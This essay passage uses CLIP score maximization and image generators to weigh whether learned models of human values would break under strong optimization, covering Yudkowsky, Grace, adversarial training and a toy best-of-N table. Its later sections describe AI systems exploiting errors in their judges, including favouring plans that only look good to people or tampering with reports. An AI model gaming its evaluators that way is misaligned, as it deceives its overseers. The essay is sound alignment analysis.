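Yudkowsky argues against expecting every intelligent system to acquire the missing values because they are useful. An efficient system, he says, would explore only as much as needed to find a good option and then repeat it. Human boredom, which makes people seek novelty for its own sake, is one product of evolution and not a requirement for intelligence. A comment on *On the fragility of values* correctly objects that something can be plentiful without anyone maximizing it, as carbon dioxide is in the modern economy. But carbon dioxide is a by-product of things people do want, so the objection applies only to values that other goals happen to produce.

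Yudkowsky wrote his essay twelve years before CLIP, so applying its argument to CLIP's pictures is an inference that goes beyond the essay. Still, some of the failures are similar to his examples. A generator that writes a misspelled number above a picture of turtles indicates the right count without drawing that many turtles, somewhat as the second mind has the feeling of discovery without discovering anything. A generator that repeats its best picture for every prompt resembles the mind without boredom.

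Noise differs from Yudkowsky's examples, which leave a value out of the goal entirely. CLIP clearly responds to the shape of a dog in photographs, but nothing guarantees that an image without that shape will score lower. So a learned model of values might include boredom, apply it correctly in every familiar case, and still give its top score to a future without boredom.

### Generated faces have noses

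Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, uses image generators to answer Yudkowsky's claim that human values are fragile. Generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose, although human faces could also be called fragile, since a face without a nose no longer looks typical. Grace shows eight unselected generated faces, and recalls once seeing one made of neon green goo. Grace thinks people who forget boredom when writing down their values are making the same kind of mistake as a child who forgets the nose when drawing from memory, and that a system that learned from a great deal of data would make smaller errors.

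Grace adds that small errors may be harmless. People's values differ, and the same person might reach different values after long reflection, depending on chance events along the way. An AI whose values fell within that range would be no worse, on average, than putting another person in charge. Grace also can't think of a specific value system that is close enough to human values to result from training but would still be disastrous.

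*Ironing Out the Squiggles* accepts much of this. Image generators don't leave out nostrils, and language models put English adjectives in the conventional order without anyone programming the rule. But the essay argues that a function that correctly judges nearly all natural inputs may still be unsafe when it guides an enormous search for unnatural ones.

CLIP is a better test of that reply than a face generator, because people have both generated images from its embeddings and maximized its score. DALL-E 2's decoder produces ordinary pictures from CLIP embeddings, while maximizing CLIP's score over pixels usually produces noise. Success at generating typical faces is therefore little evidence of what image a model trained to score faces would rate highest. It does count against the narrower fear that machine learning will miss whole components of a complicated concept.

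A system can also know things that its objective does not use. *varieties of doom* (2025) argues, against the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 account, that AI systems will probably understand what people mean by their goals before they are superintelligent. A commenter replies that Bostrom had already allowed for such understanding and did not think it solved the problem. CLIP is a modest example of the gap. Its image embeddings contain information about which object has which colour, but its score makes little use of that information, which would help only if someone built the score to use it.

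### Systems that don't maximize

Perhaps no capable system needs to search for the highest score. Grace describes a household robot made of a huge number of simple rules, such as moving north when it is in the hallway. It could tidy a house reliably without looking for strange new ways to do so. Grace notes that employers often prefer people who predictably follow rules to people who pursue the company's success in unforeseen ways. If maximizing is as dangerous as the argument implies, buyers have a reason to avoid systems that do it.

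Some alignment researchers go further and argue that values guide a search without being its target. A person who cares about a friend picks something nice to do for them, and doesn't look for the plan that would most strongly trigger the feeling of being a good friend. If that person noticed that a line of thought was likely to end in self-deception, they would have a reason to drop it, because self-deception doesn't help the friend.

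This is a good reason not to assume that every AI system will choose the way pixel optimization does. But even a system that only compares plans it generates is selecting for high scores, and the selection gets stronger as it compares more plans. As a toy example, suppose each plan's true value follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its score is that value plus an independent error with the same spread. A plan's true value is then, on average, half its score. Now suppose one plan in a million is faulty, with a score of 10 but a true value of 0, the average for all plans.

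| Plans compared | Average true value of the winner |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 100 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 2.7 |
| 10 million | 0 |

The last figure would be about 3.75 without the faulty plans. When they are included, more search improves the result for a long time and then erases the whole gain, and the first three rows show no sign of the coming drop. The numbers are invented, but best-of-N selection with CLIP fits the upper rows, since the general grade improved when Ma and colleagues chose among about 96 pictures.

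How far down the table a system goes depends on what people ask it to do. It can tidy a house using plans much like those that have worked before. But finding a cure for a disease that no researcher has been able to cure requires a plan unlike the ones people already have, and people who want that cure will be tempted to let the system consider a very large number of plans.

### Keeping to ordinary outcomes

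A generator prior turned CLIP's score into a usable guide, and a prior over outcomes might do the same for a model of values. The system would maximize

L(x) + λ · log p(x)

which is the general problem of CLIP-guided synthesis with L in place of the CLIP score. Here p(x) is how probable an outcome or plan is by ordinary standards.

The prior works well for pictures partly because someone who asks for a dog usually wants a fairly ordinary dog. Good futures may be less ordinary. In 1750, a world without smallpox would have been far outside anyone's experience. Under the formula, an outcome a billion times less probable than its rival must score at least λ · ln(10⁹), or about 20.7λ, higher to match it. This requirement is the same for a world without smallpox as for an equally improbable worthless one. The formula can separate the two only through L, which is the part in doubt. A large λ rules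 out both, and lowering it admits either one if its score is high enough.

A generator's prior does not correct the learned score. CLIP has the same weights whether it scores a bare grid of pixels or the output of a strong diffusion model, so its false maxima remain even when the generator can't produce them. In OpenAI's GLIDE comparison, people preferred classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance, which suggests that some of CLIP's errors still affect the generator's output.

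A prior also does not protect against common faults, such as stereotypes in pictures of nurses and mechanics. Many ordinary outcomes in history were unjust, so a system that stayed close to them could preserve the injustice, and a learned score with the same bias would not penalize it.

These drawbacks may be acceptable for limited tasks. Someone who wants a good ordinary outcome can use a strong prior, accept less improvement, and avoid most of the strange failures. The argument is strongest against using a prior as the only safeguard for a system meant to find something radically new.

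### Removing the false maxima

The remaining hope is to correct the score itself. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* quotes a 2018 exchange in which Yudkowsky and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed about whether this would work. Yudkowsky expected networks trained by gradient descent to keep "weird squiggles", special inputs on which the learned function departs from what people intended, and thought more computing power alone would not remove them. Christiano guessed that classifying every altered image correctly takes a larger model and more data than classifying most of them correctly, and that adversarial training would probably succeed with enough of both.

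The essay leans cautiously toward Christiano's view, mainly because of an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They trained image classifiers to resist small adversarial changes, then searched for larger changes that would still alter the classifiers' answers. These changes had a length of up to 30, compared with a typical distance of about 130 between two ImageNet pictures. People who saw the altered pictures for up to 0.8 seconds also changed their answers, while random changes of the same length had no effect. The changes that fooled the retrained classifiers were no longer just noise to people. Plain gradient ascent also produced recognizable pictures when used with the retrained CLIP models, which also supports Christiano's view.

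Fort and Whitaker showed that a different search over ordinary CLIP can avoid noise. Their search is less likely to reach the false maxima, but the maxima still exist, so this is enough only as long as nobody uses another search.

Attempts to repair these failures have a less encouraging record. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research organisation FAR.AI, criticizes the common assumption that systems will automatically become robust as they become more capable. Its main evidence is that even game-playing systems of the AlphaZero type, superhuman in their narrow domain, proved highly vulnerable to adversarial attack. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, a computer security researcher presents the history of adversarial machine learning as a warning to alignment researchers about where they might be in ten years. Freiberger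 and colleagues trained CLIP on images that had fooled it and soon found new ones that did.

Adversarial training is also harder to apply to values than to pictures. With pictures, the training can reuse the original label, because a tiny change to a photograph of a dog leaves it a photograph of a dog. A comment on *Ironing Out the Squiggles* points out that no equally simple rule exists for how good a situation is. If the adversary is a superintelligence rearranging the world, it is unclear which changes the training should allow for. Asking people about each case would be slow and expensive, and their own judgements of value may have adversarial examples.

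### How far CLIP can stand in for a model of values

Most of the pictures come from models that are small and old by current standards, and some faults shrink in stronger systems. The best vision-language models, for example, resisted the misleading sticky notes that fooled CLIP, although larger CLIP models resisted them no better than smaller ones. Another comment on the essay says that an excessive reliance on fine detail, which adversarial examples had seemed to reveal, did not persist in larger vision models. CLIP's particular errors are therefore poor evidence about future systems. The tendency of selection to expose a judge's errors is better evidence, because it has appeared with several kinds of judge, including vision-language models.

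A search over pixels is freer than an agent acting in the world, because it can set every colour value independently, while the agent can only bring about physically possible outcomes. Physics therefore restricts the agent somewhat as a generator restricts a picture. This weakens the analogy between image synthesis and a system that evaluates the world itself. It weakens the analogy less for a system that evaluates a camera image, a written report or its own prediction, since those can be wrong or tampered with while the world stays the same.

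CLIP may be more like a model of values than it seems. A model that learns from people's choices between two options is also trained only to rank the options in its data, so it extrapolates when it scores an option unlike any of those, as CLIP does when it scores noise.

In *image generation and alignment*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant asks why writers on alignment pay so much less attention to image models than to language models. One reply suggests that vision seems less threatening because many animals have long seen better than humans without challenging the advantage that language gives people. That may be a sound reason to worry less about image models, but they are still useful as evidence about maximizing. Their harmlessness is convenient for this purpose, because anyone can safely run the search and look at the result.

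The largest difference is that people can check a picture by looking at it. A person can see within a second that speckle is not a spaniel, which is how we know CLIP's score was wrong. A plan for a society might take decades to show its faults, and people could disagree about whether they were faults. Even in pictures, appearances can hide an error. The Dream Fields objects scored well under a separate CLIP model until Poole and colleagues removed the colours and exposed the shapes. If a system chose futures for how good they looked to people, those people would no longer be independent judges, for the same reason that CLIP's score isn't a fair test of a picture made to maximize it.

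The consequences of a mistake differ too. Black and colleagues could train a generator until its pictures deteriorated and then go back to an earlier version. A developer whose system has acted on a bad plan may be able to restore the earlier model but not undo the plan's effects.
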